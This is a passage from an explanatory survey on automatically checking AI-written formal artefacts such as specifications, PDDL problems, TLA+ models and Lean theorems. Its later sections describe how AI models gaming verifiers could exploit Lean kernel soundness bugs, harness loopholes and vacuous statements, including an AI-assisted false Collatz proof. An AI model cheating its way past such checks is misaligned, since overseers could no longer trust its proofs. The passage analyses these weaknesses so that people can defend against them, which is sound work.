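Most of the failures behind the drop from 75.9% to 13.4% occurred because GPT-4o's specifications allowed invalid inputs, rather than because its postconditions were wrong on valid inputs that the tests didn't cover. The prompt hadn't asked for a precondition to exclude invalid inputs. For example, one function finds the largest prime factor of a number, which must be greater than 1 and not itself prime, and CrossHair reported an error for the number 1. When Richter and Wehrheim supplied the correct preconditions, the postconditions from the first prompt scored only about ten points lower than those from the second.

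Models can write preconditions when asked. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested 24 models on 40 tasks and found that they were generally better at writing preconditions than postconditions.

Richter and Wehrheim call a specification "sound" if no correct program violates it, and "complete" if every faulty program does. So an unsound specification is too strong and an incomplete one is too weak. A precondition that allows invalid inputs also makes a specification unsound, as with the number 1 above. For postconditions, Agarwal and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

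Nobody can test a specification against every faulty program, so Richter and Wehrheim used *mutants*, which are faulty variants of a correct program. Their mutants were incorrect solutions that an earlier version of ChatGPT had written from the same descriptions, with a median of 55 per function. With the prompt for both conditions, only 25.2% of GPT-4o's specifications avoided false alarms and also allowed CrossHair to catch every mutant. The figure rose to 31.4% when they supplied inputs known to trigger the errors, so that CrossHair didn't have to find them. More than half of the 72.8% that had seemed fine were therefore too weak to exclude every mutant.

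Imperfect specifications can still help find real errors. On a set of 31 known bugs in introductory Python programs, CrossHair found 14 using specifications from the prompt that asked for both preconditions and postconditions. With postconditions alone, it found between three and five, depending on the model. It also found a problem in a supposedly correct program for approximating square roots. The documentation required an error smaller than a given limit, but the program allowed an error equal to the limit. When a specification reveals a mismatch like this, a person has to decide whether to change the text or the program.

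### Specifications for faulty programs

A verifier is most useful when nobody knows yet whether a program is correct. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 C programs (500 correct, 903 faulty) for 500 contest problems. They gave language models, including GPT-5.5, the requirement and one program, without saying whether the program was correct. The model wrote a specification, and the verifier Frama-C checked the program against it. A faithful specification should make verification fail if the program is faulty.

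Suppose the requirement is to count the numbers in a list that are at least 10, but the program counts only those greater than 10. In the study's terms, the model's specification could be:

- correct, if it requires a count of the numbers that are at least 10, so that verification fails,
- weak, if it requires only that the result be between 0 and the length of the list, so that the program passes,
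- misled, if it copies the program's mistake and requires a count of the numbers greater than 10, so that the program also passes,
- wrong, if verification fails but the specification doesn't match the requirement either.

The researchers sorted the specifications automatically by running each program on up to 40 test cases and checking for violations of its specification. But a weak specification and a misled one both accept the faulty program's wrong answers, so these runs are poor evidence of which kind a specification is.

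Some specifications for faulty programs passed verification because they were weak or misled. More elaborate prompts, including one that had the model first work out the conditions from the requirement alone, didn't fully solve the problem. When the program was correct, adding the requirement to the prompt didn't increase the share of specifications that passed. Acceptance rates on correct programs therefore can't show whether a model uses the requirement.

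The researchers also compared their method with HoarePrompt, in which a language model reasons about the program step by step in ordinary English. HoarePrompt was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement. Frama-C's verdicts are more rigorous than a language model's reasoning, but this doesn't help if the specification repeats the program's mistake.

### Who writes the cases?

The quality of the wrong outputs depends on how they are made. Yang and colleagues made ten for each exercise by changing operators in a correct program. Every specification that accepted all the right outputs also rejected all the wrong ones. They conclude that specifications for simple exercises are usually precise if they accept all the right outputs, but their check may have been too easy. Gemini first judged whether the specification accepted each wrong output, and tried to prove it only if it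 judged that it did, so a wrong judgement could hide a fault. On Verus-SpecGym, invalid inputs and wrong outputs together lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 19 points, although Verus-SpecGym's problems are also harder.

Mutants also cause difficulty when a problem has several right answers. A test may treat a mutant's answer as wrong only because it differs from the reference program's, and so penalise a faithful specification for accepting it. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by using Codeforces' own judgement of each output.

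If an AI writes both the specification and the test cases, both depend on the same reading of the problem. Suppose it overlooks the word "leftmost" in the search problem. Its specification will accept any position where *k* occurs, and its test cases will probably either do the same or contain no repeated numbers, so they will all pass. Such tests can still catch slips in the formula, such as < in place of ≤, but they only check whether the specification matches what the AI understood, not whether it understood the problem correctly.

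*AuXSpec* takes several precautions against this. The correct outputs come from existing solutions, and the researchers fix all the cases before the AI starts to write. Once a part of the file has passed its checks, the AI can't change it later to make another part pass. Even so, an expert who reviewed the 300 benchmark problems by hand found errors in 21. In nine problems, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed couldn't reveal it.

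The researchers also reviewed 100 specifications that had passed the tests and the AI judges, all written by models they had specially trained. They confirmed that 90 were correct, and all the errors in the other ten were in the conditions for valid inputs. Those conditions may be the hardest part to test well, since people rarely record inputs that a program shouldn't receive. Even with the hacks, the median task in Verus-SpecGym has only 12 invalid inputs, compared with 97 valid ones.

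## Which other kinds of artefact can be checked automatically?

Game rules and function specifications aren't special cases. An automatic check can work for any artefact that meets four conditions:

1. Its language gives every well-formed text an exact meaning.
2. An engine can run the text or analyse it.
3. Somebody has a trusted object to compare it with, such as a reference, a set of judged examples or a list of required properties.
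4. Search, sampling or proof can cover enough of its behaviour for a mismatch to show up.

Almost anything written for a computer has an exact meaning and a program that can run or evaluate it. Fewer artefacts have a trusted reference to compare the results against, and how much confidence a pass justifies depends largely on that comparison. For example, a warehouse robot's plan can run without errors and still deliver the wrong boxes.

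### Planning problems

A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Many planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which divides a task into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, the facts that must be true before each one and the facts it changes. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start and those that must be true at the end. Usually people supply the domain file, and a language model writes the problem file from a request in English.

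Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and a user asks for a tower with A on B and B on C. The model writes a file whose goal includes only A on B. The file parses, the planner produces a plan that puts A on B, and a separate program confirms that the plan reaches the goal. The plan doesn't build the three-block tower, but the checks miss the error because none of them compares the file with the user's request.

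A comparison with a reference file would catch the mistake, but it can't just compare the texts. One correct goal might list "A on B" and "B on C", while another adds that C is on the table and that nothing is on A. With only three blocks, the extra facts follow from the others, so the two files describe the same task. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, developed a test that allows for this:

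1. Turn each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. Labelled links show which object comes first in a fact, so that "A on B" differs from "B on A".
2. Add to each goal every fact that holds in all the reachable situations where the goal is met.
3. Look for a way to rename the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

The test provably succeeds exactly when the two files describe equivalent problems. If the user asks for "a tower of height 3" without naming blocks, the test compares the starting situations and the goals separately, so it accepts any choice of blocks. The second step needs special code for each domain, so the benchmark covers only three: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

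Of the files written by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested in 2024, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. Part of the problem was notation. The models often declared types for objects in domains that don't use types, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used a stricter set of checks that a developer could run without a reference. A file had to parse, fit the domain file and have a valid plan, and a language model acting as critic had to approve it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the files and had up to three attempts at each. The researchers then compared the results with references. These are the percentages when the prompt included one worked example:

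| Problems | Accepted | Matched the reference | Accepted without matching | Matched but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3 | 41.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Depots, logistics and satellites | 48.3 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| Problems with durations or quantities | 73.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

The 6.7% probably understates how many files were faithful. A match allows different object names but requires the same objects, facts, numbers and quantity to optimise, and a faithful file can differ in some of these. The middle row shows files that were rejected even though they matched their references. Such files should parse and have a plan, so most of these rejections probably came from the critic. The critic's feedback may also have made some files worse, since the share of matching files fell from 71.7% to 65.0% during the repairs.

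When the researchers judged 24 files by hand, they agreed with the critic on only 13. The critic had rejected 12 files, eight of which were faithful, and accepted 12, three of which were not. They report a similar pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose files often passed the checks but matched the references less consistently.

The gap between solvable and correct isn't always this large. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that a small model they trained solved 70.8% of its tasks, and 66.3% faithfully. Narrower tasks also help. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate only the goals, which video game testers had written informally. All six were right more than 92% of the time.

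If several encodings are acceptable, a checker can test the plan instead of the file. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 23 domains in which the AI writes both files, a planner finds a plan, and a trusted simulator carries it out. The plan passes if every action is possible and the goal is true at the end. This doesn't require a unique reference file, but it can miss a restriction omitted from the AI's file if the plan happens to respect that restriction anyway.

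Many requests in these benchmarks are already close to PDDL. One in Planetarium begins "Your arm is empty. b1 is clear. b1 is on the table." Converting such sentences tests whether a model can transcribe accurately more than whether it can work out what someone wants from a vague request.

### Two processes and a lock

A model checker needs a description of a system's possible starting states and the steps that lead from one state to the next. It follows every possible step from every starting state, then from every state it reaches, until it finds no new states. In each state, it tests the *invariants*, which are conditions that should always be true.

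Suppose two processes, A and B, share a printer, and a lock should stop them from printing at the same time. In an AI's first version, a process checks that the lock is free and then takes it in a separate step. The invariant is that A and B never print together. The model checker finds this run:

| Step | A | B | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Idle | Idle | Free |
| A checks the lock | Ready | Idle | Free |
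| B checks the lock | Ready | Ready | Free |
| A takes the lock | Printing | Ready | Taken |
| B takes the lock | Printing | Printing | Taken |

The AI fixes this by checking and taking the lock in one step. The system now has three reachable states: both processes are idle, only A is printing, or only B is printing. The invariant is true in all three, so it can never fail in this model.

Now suppose the AI makes the same correction but accidentally starts the model with the lock taken. The model also lets a process wait by doing nothing, so the checker doesn't report that the system has run out of steps. Neither process can ever print. The only reachable state is the starting one, and the invariant is true there, so the checker reports success.

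A simple safeguard is to add a claim that should be false, such as "A never prints". In the working model, the checker refutes the claim by finding a run in which A prints. In the stuck model, it confirms the claim, which reveals the mistake.

A verifier can search every state only if there are few enough of them. If each process has three local states and a lock is either free or taken, *n* processes have up to 2 × 3^*n* combinations, which is 118,098 for ten processes and about 7 billion for twenty. Engineers therefore usually check a small instance, and can miss faults that occur only with more processes. For models with infinitely many states, people can write proofs for a program to check, as *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) explains.

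### System models in TLA+

Engineers use TLA+, a language for models of this kind, to look for design errors in distributed systems before building them. Its model checker, TLC, reads a configuration file that sets the size of the instance and lists the properties to check.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write TLA+ specifications from English descriptions of 100 systems, whose original specifications came from public repositories. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate on the TLC model checker, at 16%, though 87% of its outputs parsed. Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, 30 of 300 outputs passed.

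Eighteen of those 30 passes meant very little. Nine models, like the stuck printer, never left their starting state, although the originals did. The other nine checked only that each variable had the right type of value. Excluding these 18 lowers the pass rate from 10.0% to 4.0%.

The researchers also report a lower figure of 1.7%, which is harder to interpret. They replaced each invariant with "true" and counted the original pass as meaningful only if TLC then reported a failure. But "true" holds in every state, so any new failure must have had another cause, such as another part of the file that used the same formula.

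The default score is also too low for some models. TLC looks up properties by name, and the descriptions often omit the names. For example, the description of one synchronisation protocol never mentions `TypeOK` or `BarrierProperty`, but an output fails if it uses other names for these properties. When new outputs were generated with the required names in the prompt, the pass rate was 18.7%.

In a later study, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, found such a hidden name in 78 of 111 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11.3% of the time on those tasks and 68.5% of the time on the rest. The researchers therefore built a grader that compares behaviour. It looks for a way to pair the variables in the AI's model with those in the reference, then uses TLC to check two things:

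- Everything the AI's model can do is also possible in the reference, and satisfies the reference's own properties.
- Everything the reference can do is also possible in the AI's model.

The second check rejects a model that never changes state. The original grader would accept an AI's invariant even if it was defined as "true", and using the reference's properties closes this other loophole. The new grader rejected all 105 faulty versions of the references that the researchers made to test it.

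On the 90 tasks that the new grader could handle, Opus 4.8 scored 38.4%, compared with 31.8% under the old grader. GPT-5 scored 10.9%. Some correct models may still fail, for example if they split one of the reference's variables into two.

The original models are public, so the language models could have memorised them. To test this, the researchers gave everything random names. Opus 4.8's score fell by only 3.1 points, which could be due to chance. Familiar names therefore explain little of its score, although it could still have memorised the structure of a published model.

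Both studies need a finished TLA+ model for comparison, which a new system usually doesn't have. If the system has already been built, its source code can be used for comparison instead, as in the benchmark SysMoBench.

### From random tests to theorems

Some programmers already write *property-based tests*. Each test states a general rule that the code should obey, such as that sorting any list returns the same items in order, and a library checks the rule on random inputs. If someone translates the code and the rule into Lean, a proof can show that the rule holds for every input.

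*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected these tests from public Python projects. Most were copies, and the released collection has 7,413 distinct tests. (An earlier summary by Galois, the company where much of the work took place, gives 11,039.) AI agents managed to translate 2,623 of the tests into Lean, often several times each, which produced 9,415 problems. Each problem contains one or more theorems that a model has to prove or disprove. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 solved an average of 70% of a sample of 100 easy problems and 49% of a sample of 100 hard ones.

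To judge whether a theorem states the rule that the programmer tested, the researchers score the structural similarity of the test and the theorem from 0 to 1, using measures such as how many of the test's inputs and assertions reappear in Lean. The median score is 0.65, and they warn that a high score doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

One of their examples scored 0.75. The original program stores alerts under reference numbers, so a new alert replaces an old one with the same number, and some messages delete alerts. The Lean version adds each alert to the end of a list, and its theorem says that adding a list of alerts one at a time gives back the same list. The theorem is true, but it describes a different program. The agent had never seen the code that stores the alerts. The score didn't reflect this, because a translation automatically gets full marks for covering the supporting code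 if the system finds none. This happened in 40.3% of the problems.

The original Python code could provide a better comparison. As with game rules, a checker could run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, at least for the 59% of problems that include a complete Lean version of the function. It would need to choose the inputs carefully. In the example, the test's generator never repeats a reference number, so it would never trigger the replacement of an old alert.

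Some rules, such as "the response takes less than 100 milliseconds", also have no meaningful counterpart in Lean, because the agents replace databases, clocks and other outside systems with abstract placeholders.

### Mathematical statements

Translating a mathematical statement into Lean can change its meaning in ways that are easy to miss. For example, *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is true for all integers. If the translation uses natural numbers instead, the claim is false, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A prover can expose this mistake by finding the counterexample, but it won't expose a translation that is true and easier to prove than the original, or one whose assumptions contradict each other.

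If a trusted translation of a theorem exists, a prover can try to show that the AI's translation is equivalent to it. This test is weaker for theorems than for function contracts, because two postconditions can be compared by checking which outputs each accepts, whereas all true theorems are logically equivalent. For example, "2 + 2 = 4 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true" is correct because both sides are true. For the test to be useful, the prover has to be limited to simple steps, such as expanding definitions, so that it can't prove each side separately. It will then fail to recognise some faithful translations that are worded differently.

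A translation can also ask for less than the original problem. Suppose the task is to find the number *x* that minimises

*f*(*x*) = ½*ax*² − *bx*, where *a* > 0.

The answer is *x* = *b*/*a*. If the Lean version says only that a minimum exists, a model can prove it from general facts about continuous functions without finding the answer. In *Construction-Verification*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that language models often do this on a vector version of the problem. Their benchmark, AMBER, therefore requires the model first to define *x* in terms of *a* and *b*, and then to prove that this *x* minimises *f*.

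This requirement may still leave a gap. Lean has an operator that means "some object with this property", and a definition could use it to refer to the minimum without calculating it. The benchmark would need a rule against such definitions.

### Chip designs and access policies

Chip designers write *assertions* about how signals should behave over time. For example, an assertion might require that a component receive a grant one to three clock cycles after each request it sends. In SystemVerilog, a common language for chip design, this is `req |-> ##[1:3] gnt`. A model checker can search the design for a run that violates the assertion, and a simulator can check it on sample runs.

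If an AI writes `|=>` instead of `|->`, the count starts one cycle later, so the grant has to arrive after two to four cycles instead of one to three. The two assertions give different verdicts only if the grant arrives only in cycle 1 or only in cycle 4, which are two of the 16 possible patterns of grants over four cycles. A checker with a reference assertion can go through all 16 and find both. Without a reference, it can only compare the assertion with the design, and it misses the error if the design always sends its grant in the second cycle, because both assertions pass.

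Even a correct assertion covers only the behaviour it mentions. An assertion about what happens after a request can also pass because the design never sends one, and the vacuity test in *LASA* checks for this.

An access policy states who may do what with which files or services. Automated verifiers can check policies particularly well because each decision depends on a few properties of the request, such as the user's group and the file's location. Suppose a company wants to let contractors read its project files but not its payroll files. An AI writes one rule that lets everyone read everything and another that blocks contractors from the folder `/payroll`. The security team requires that no contractor can read a file labelled "payroll". A program can turn the policy and this requirement into formulas, and an SMT solver can look for a request that the policy allows but the requirement forbids.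 It finds a contractor's request to read a file labelled "payroll" in `/archive`.

A new policy can also be checked against an older one. The solver can prove that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked, or find a request that only the new policy allows. The same approach works for configurations such as firewall rules, which determine which computers can connect to each other. Each of these checks relies on the labels being right. If someone has labelled a payroll file "project", a policy that passes the check can still expose the file.

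### How far each check reaches

The table orders the artefacts by how much of people's intent a checker can cover, from most to least. The order is a judgement, and it assumes a good comparison is available wherever the table lists one.

| Artefact | Main checker | Trusted comparison | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access policy | SMT solver | An older policy or a list of forbidden requests | Whether labels and groups are right |
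| Planning problem in a simple domain | Graph comparison | A reference problem | Whether the domain file fits the real world |
| Hardware assertion | Model checker | A reference assertion | Behaviour that no assertion mentions |
| Rules of a known game | Simulator | A trusted program | Rules that the sampled games don't trigger |
| Function contract | Verifier or test runner | A reference or judged cases | Mistakes in the reference, or cases nobody listed |
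| TLA+ model | Model checker | A reference model | Larger instances and differences from the real system |
| Python test translated into Lean | Proof kernel | The original test | Whether the theorem means the same as the test |
| Mathematical statement | Proof kernel | Usually a person reading it | Whether it is the intended statement |
| Invented game | Simulator | General measures such as balance | Whether people enjoy playing it |
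| Legal or ethical rule in code | Rule engine | Past decisions, at best | What the rule's general terms mean in a new case |

An artefact can be much harder to check in practice than its place in the table suggests. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current methods for checking translated specifications rely on reference specifications or reference runs, and neither exists for a new domain.

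### Rules that only look formal

Some legal rules are easy to check once they are in code. If a tax applies above a fixed income, the threshold is in the law, and the tax office's worked examples can serve as test cases. Other rules are harder to check because they use terms that the law leaves open. Suppose a landlord must give "reasonable notice" before entering a flat, and an AI writes `notice_hours >= 24`. The program gives a definite answer in every case, and a solver can prove that it never contradicts the other rules in the file, but the solver can't prove that 24 hours is reasonable notice.

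But another programmer might write 48 hours instead. A solver can find a case where the two versions disagree, such as 30 hours' notice, but it can't determine which is right. Neither number is a trusted reference until a legislature or court adopts it. Court decisions can provide some test cases, but a decision about a routine inspection may not settle what counts as reasonable notice for a burst pipe.

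In ethical rules, a function name can hide the same difficulty. A developer might write "never humiliate anyone" as a requirement that `humiliating(message)` is false for every message an AI system sends. A verifier can prove that the system meets this requirement. But if the function is a classifier trained on people's judgements, the proof shows only that the system never sends a message the classifier labels humiliating. People disagree about whether a particular joke is humiliating, so collecting more judgements won't necessarily produce a single answer to check against.

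## Can the checker itself be wrong?

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Developers take particular care over proof kernels because people rely on them to check proofs that nobody reads. Even so, in July 2026 Lean's developers released fixes, six days apart, for two bugs that could make the kernel accept false theorems. Someone writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to run into either bug, but an AI system that tries everything it can to get a proof accepted is more likely to find them.

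### What has to be right

To prove a theorem in Lean, the author writes a statement and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called *tactics*, such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction". Lean runs the tactics and converts the result into a *proof term*, a long expression in which every logical step is explicit. The kernel checks this term against a fixed set of rules. If the term passes, Lean adds the theorem to the facts that later proofs may use.

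Tactics can be complicated and even faulty without doing harm, since a bad tactic produces a term that the kernel rejects. The kernel is much smaller than the rest of Lean, so there is less code that has to be right. But a pass also depends on a few other things, which together make up the *trusted base*:

| What has to be right | What can happen if it isn't |
|---|---|
| The statement | The proof is valid but proves something other than what was meant |
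| The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof | The author can assume what they were supposed to prove |
| The kernel | A wrong step counts as a right one |
| The compiler, if the proof uses it | A wrong calculation counts as a proof |
| The harness, the program that runs Lean and records the result | A theorem counts as proved although the kernel never checked it |

A proof may depend on the compiler when it needs a long calculation, for example to show that a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation, but slowly. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that bugs in this process have led to proofs of *False*, and recommends that evaluations forbid or restrict the tactic.

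False is Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can prove False can prove every other statement. Lean's developers call a bug that lets someone prove False a *soundness bug*.

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have a larger trusted base because the translation into formulas and the SMT solver both have to be correct. They also usually produce no proof term that a second program could check.

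### Independent kernels

A small kernel is also easier to rewrite from scratch. Chris Bailey did this for Lean with nanoda, a separate kernel in Rust. A false proof then has to get past both kernels, which is hard if they have different bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares such kernels, runs each one on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

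Suppose each of two kernels has a 10% chance of containing a bug that an attacker could exploit. If the chances are independent, the chance that both kernels have such a bug is only 1%, and the attacker still has to exploit both bugs with a single proof. If the second kernel is a copy of the first in another programming language, the chance that both have such a bug is closer to 10%.

Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, is close to a copy of the official kernel, from which its developers derived it. It probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"*. The project's larger aim is to prove, in Lean, that the kernel follows Lean's logical rules. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one soundness bug.

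### Two bugs in July

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July, according to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean is processing the file. A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False. However, a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug also didn't affect *comparator*, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors.

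To use comparator, a trusted person writes the statement in one file, and the untrusted author supplies a proof in another. Comparator then works in three steps:

1. It processes the author's file in a sandbox, where metaprograms can't interfere with the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the theorem and its proof term as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts the proof term.

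Comparing statements matters because a Lean file can redefine its own notation, including the command that introduces a theorem. A reader of the untrusted file might therefore see a familiar statement that Lean interprets differently. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, comparator itself relies on a secure sandbox and a correct kernel, among other things.

The second bug was in the kernel. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Kumar's file had no missing steps, and Lean accepted it.

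On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) also dates the corrected version to 28 July.

The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of data type. An earlier stage of Lean catches the error when someone writes such a type in the normal way, so the false proof had to use a metaprogram to send the type straight to the kernel. Comparator's sandbox doesn't help here, because it protects the kernel from interference and the kernel makes this mistake without any. The proof leaves the sandbox as plain data that still contains the error, and comparator passes this data to a kernel that doesn't check for the error.

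Comparator can also run nanoda, in which case only one of the two kernels has to be right. nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a version just over a week old had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so users with the latest version were protected. Lean4Lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because the faulty code was copied from there. Lean4Lean's correctness proof didn't yet cover this part of Lean.

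The calculation with two kernels may have a limit, because both bugs came to light at about the same time. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has suggested that models had become good enough to find this kind of bug. If so, two kernels that share no code can still fail together, because the same model can search both for bugs.

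### More searching, more bugs

An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The July bugs show that finding none in Lean guaranteed little. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

After July, Lean's developers reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The release notes for the 10 August version, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list 12 changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The others mostly add precautions. Of the five soundness bugs, the Collatz bug and one other affected people who used comparator without a second kernel.

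*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean apparently accepting a very short and meaningless proof of the theorem. The company traced this to a function outside the kernel that cuts pieces out of text strings, so a correct kernel wouldn't have prevented the problem. It found the fault while trying out a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

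### Three proofs that the kernel never saw

A less dramatic bug had already affected published results. Lean's `apply?` command searches for a known theorem to finish a proof step. If it finds none, it leaves a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. In versions before 4.20.0, the placeholder and a second error could together make Lean stop before it issued this warning or sent the theorem to the kernel.

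A harness that looked only for error messages would then count the problem as solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that this had happened with at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. One problem was from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and two were from PutnamBench, which uses problems from a harder university competition.

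The kernel never received the theorems in these cases, so it made no mistake. A harness can avoid the problem by retrieving the finished theorem after the run instead of relying on the absence of errors. Comparator appears to do this, since it must export the theorem before checking it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless cite `apply?` as a problem that comparator doesn't address, because the bug operated below the level of tactics.

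### Is Lean ready for untrusted authors?

The events of July can be seen as a success, because the developers had a fix within an hour, the false proof needed separate bugs in two kernels, and an up-to-date second kernel would have stopped it. This also wasn't a case of an AI system being caught cheating, since Kumar was publicising a company that uses Candle, a verifier that he helped to write and that has its own correctness proof. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, everyone who reviewed the file could tell that it cheated, and so could Claude.

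But people examined that file because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false lemma deep inside a large AI-written codebase would attract much less attention. The post also says that Lean's designers never meant it to keep out malicious authors. Its writers, Max and Thomas, disagree about how much this matters and have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that is flawed, passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose despite attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

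Max expects that to happen because developers are likely to train models on Lean proofs, and trained models often find ways to cheat (see the next section). He adds that it's unclear whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it has reported by looking for them, or found some because a model had exploited them.

Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more AI systems that exploit them. He is betting that experts will quickly recognise any false proof. Comparator's exported data can't run any code, so people can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. The false Collatz proof fails one of the simplest tests, because Lean rejects its faulty data type when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. He worries most about volume, since a language model can write 100 million lines of code and hide a small trick among them.

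Thomas's argument is convincing for a proof that experts already suspect. It is less reassuring when a program accepts thousands of proofs that no one examines. A proof's author then needs only one exploitable bug, and can reuse it until somebody notices. Lean's advice has changed to reflect this risk. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference recommended comparator for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large rewards. The current edition adds "unaligned AI" to those cases and recommends external checkers alongside comparator.

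### Wrong statements are far more common

Mistakes in the statement are a much more ordinary problem. In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F. They wrote programs to look for common mistakes in the theorems that models are supposed to prove, and these produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, a program could certify that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other.

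The 13 versions contain 10,318 problems, so there were about 3.9 certified faults per 100 problems. This isn't quite the share of problems with a fault, because one problem can have several faults and many problems appear in more than one version. The rate also varies a great deal:

| Benchmark | Problems | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 5 |
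| CombiBench | 100 | 1 |

At most 2.5% of the problems in FormalMath, the largest benchmark, have a certified fault. In ProverBench, 199 findings concern axioms, which may give a model what it is supposed to prove. Each version of miniF2F has between 0 and 13 certified faults.

A small error in a formal statement can make a theorem vacuous, as in one FormalMath problem. The problem concerns a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … in which, for every positive whole number *n*, the terms *a*_d for all the divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2^*n*. The task is to prove that *n* divides *a*_n. The Lean version applies the condition to all natural numbers *n*, which in Lean include 0. Lean's library defines 0 as having no divisors, so for *n* = 0 the sum is 0, but 2^0 is 1. No sequence can satisfy the condition, so the theorem is vacuously true. A model could prove it without any number theory, and the kernel would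 correctly accept the proof.

Other mistakes make a theorem false. One CombiBench problem is to prove that the pairs among 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version left out the condition that the points are distinct, and if they all lie in the same place, there is only one midpoint. Some translations also leave out part of the task. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality and find the cases in which the two sides are equal, but one version in miniF2F includes only the inequality.

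Most of the remaining findings are warnings about Lean's arithmetic. For instance, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so a theorem that divides by *x* may mean something unexpected when *x* is 0. Many of these warnings are harmless. On ProverBench, a language model reviewed them and removed 35% without discarding any confirmed fault.

The certified faults are only some of the mistakes, because a program of this kind can't check whether a theorem matches its English description. Language models can attempt that comparison, but in a test on 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors and only 24% of its warnings were correct. People also make mistakes in this comparison. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that an algebra exercise in ProofNet needs a missing condition, that the vector space is finite-dimensional. But the theorem holds in any number of dimensions given the axiom of choice,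 which Lean's mathematical library accepts.

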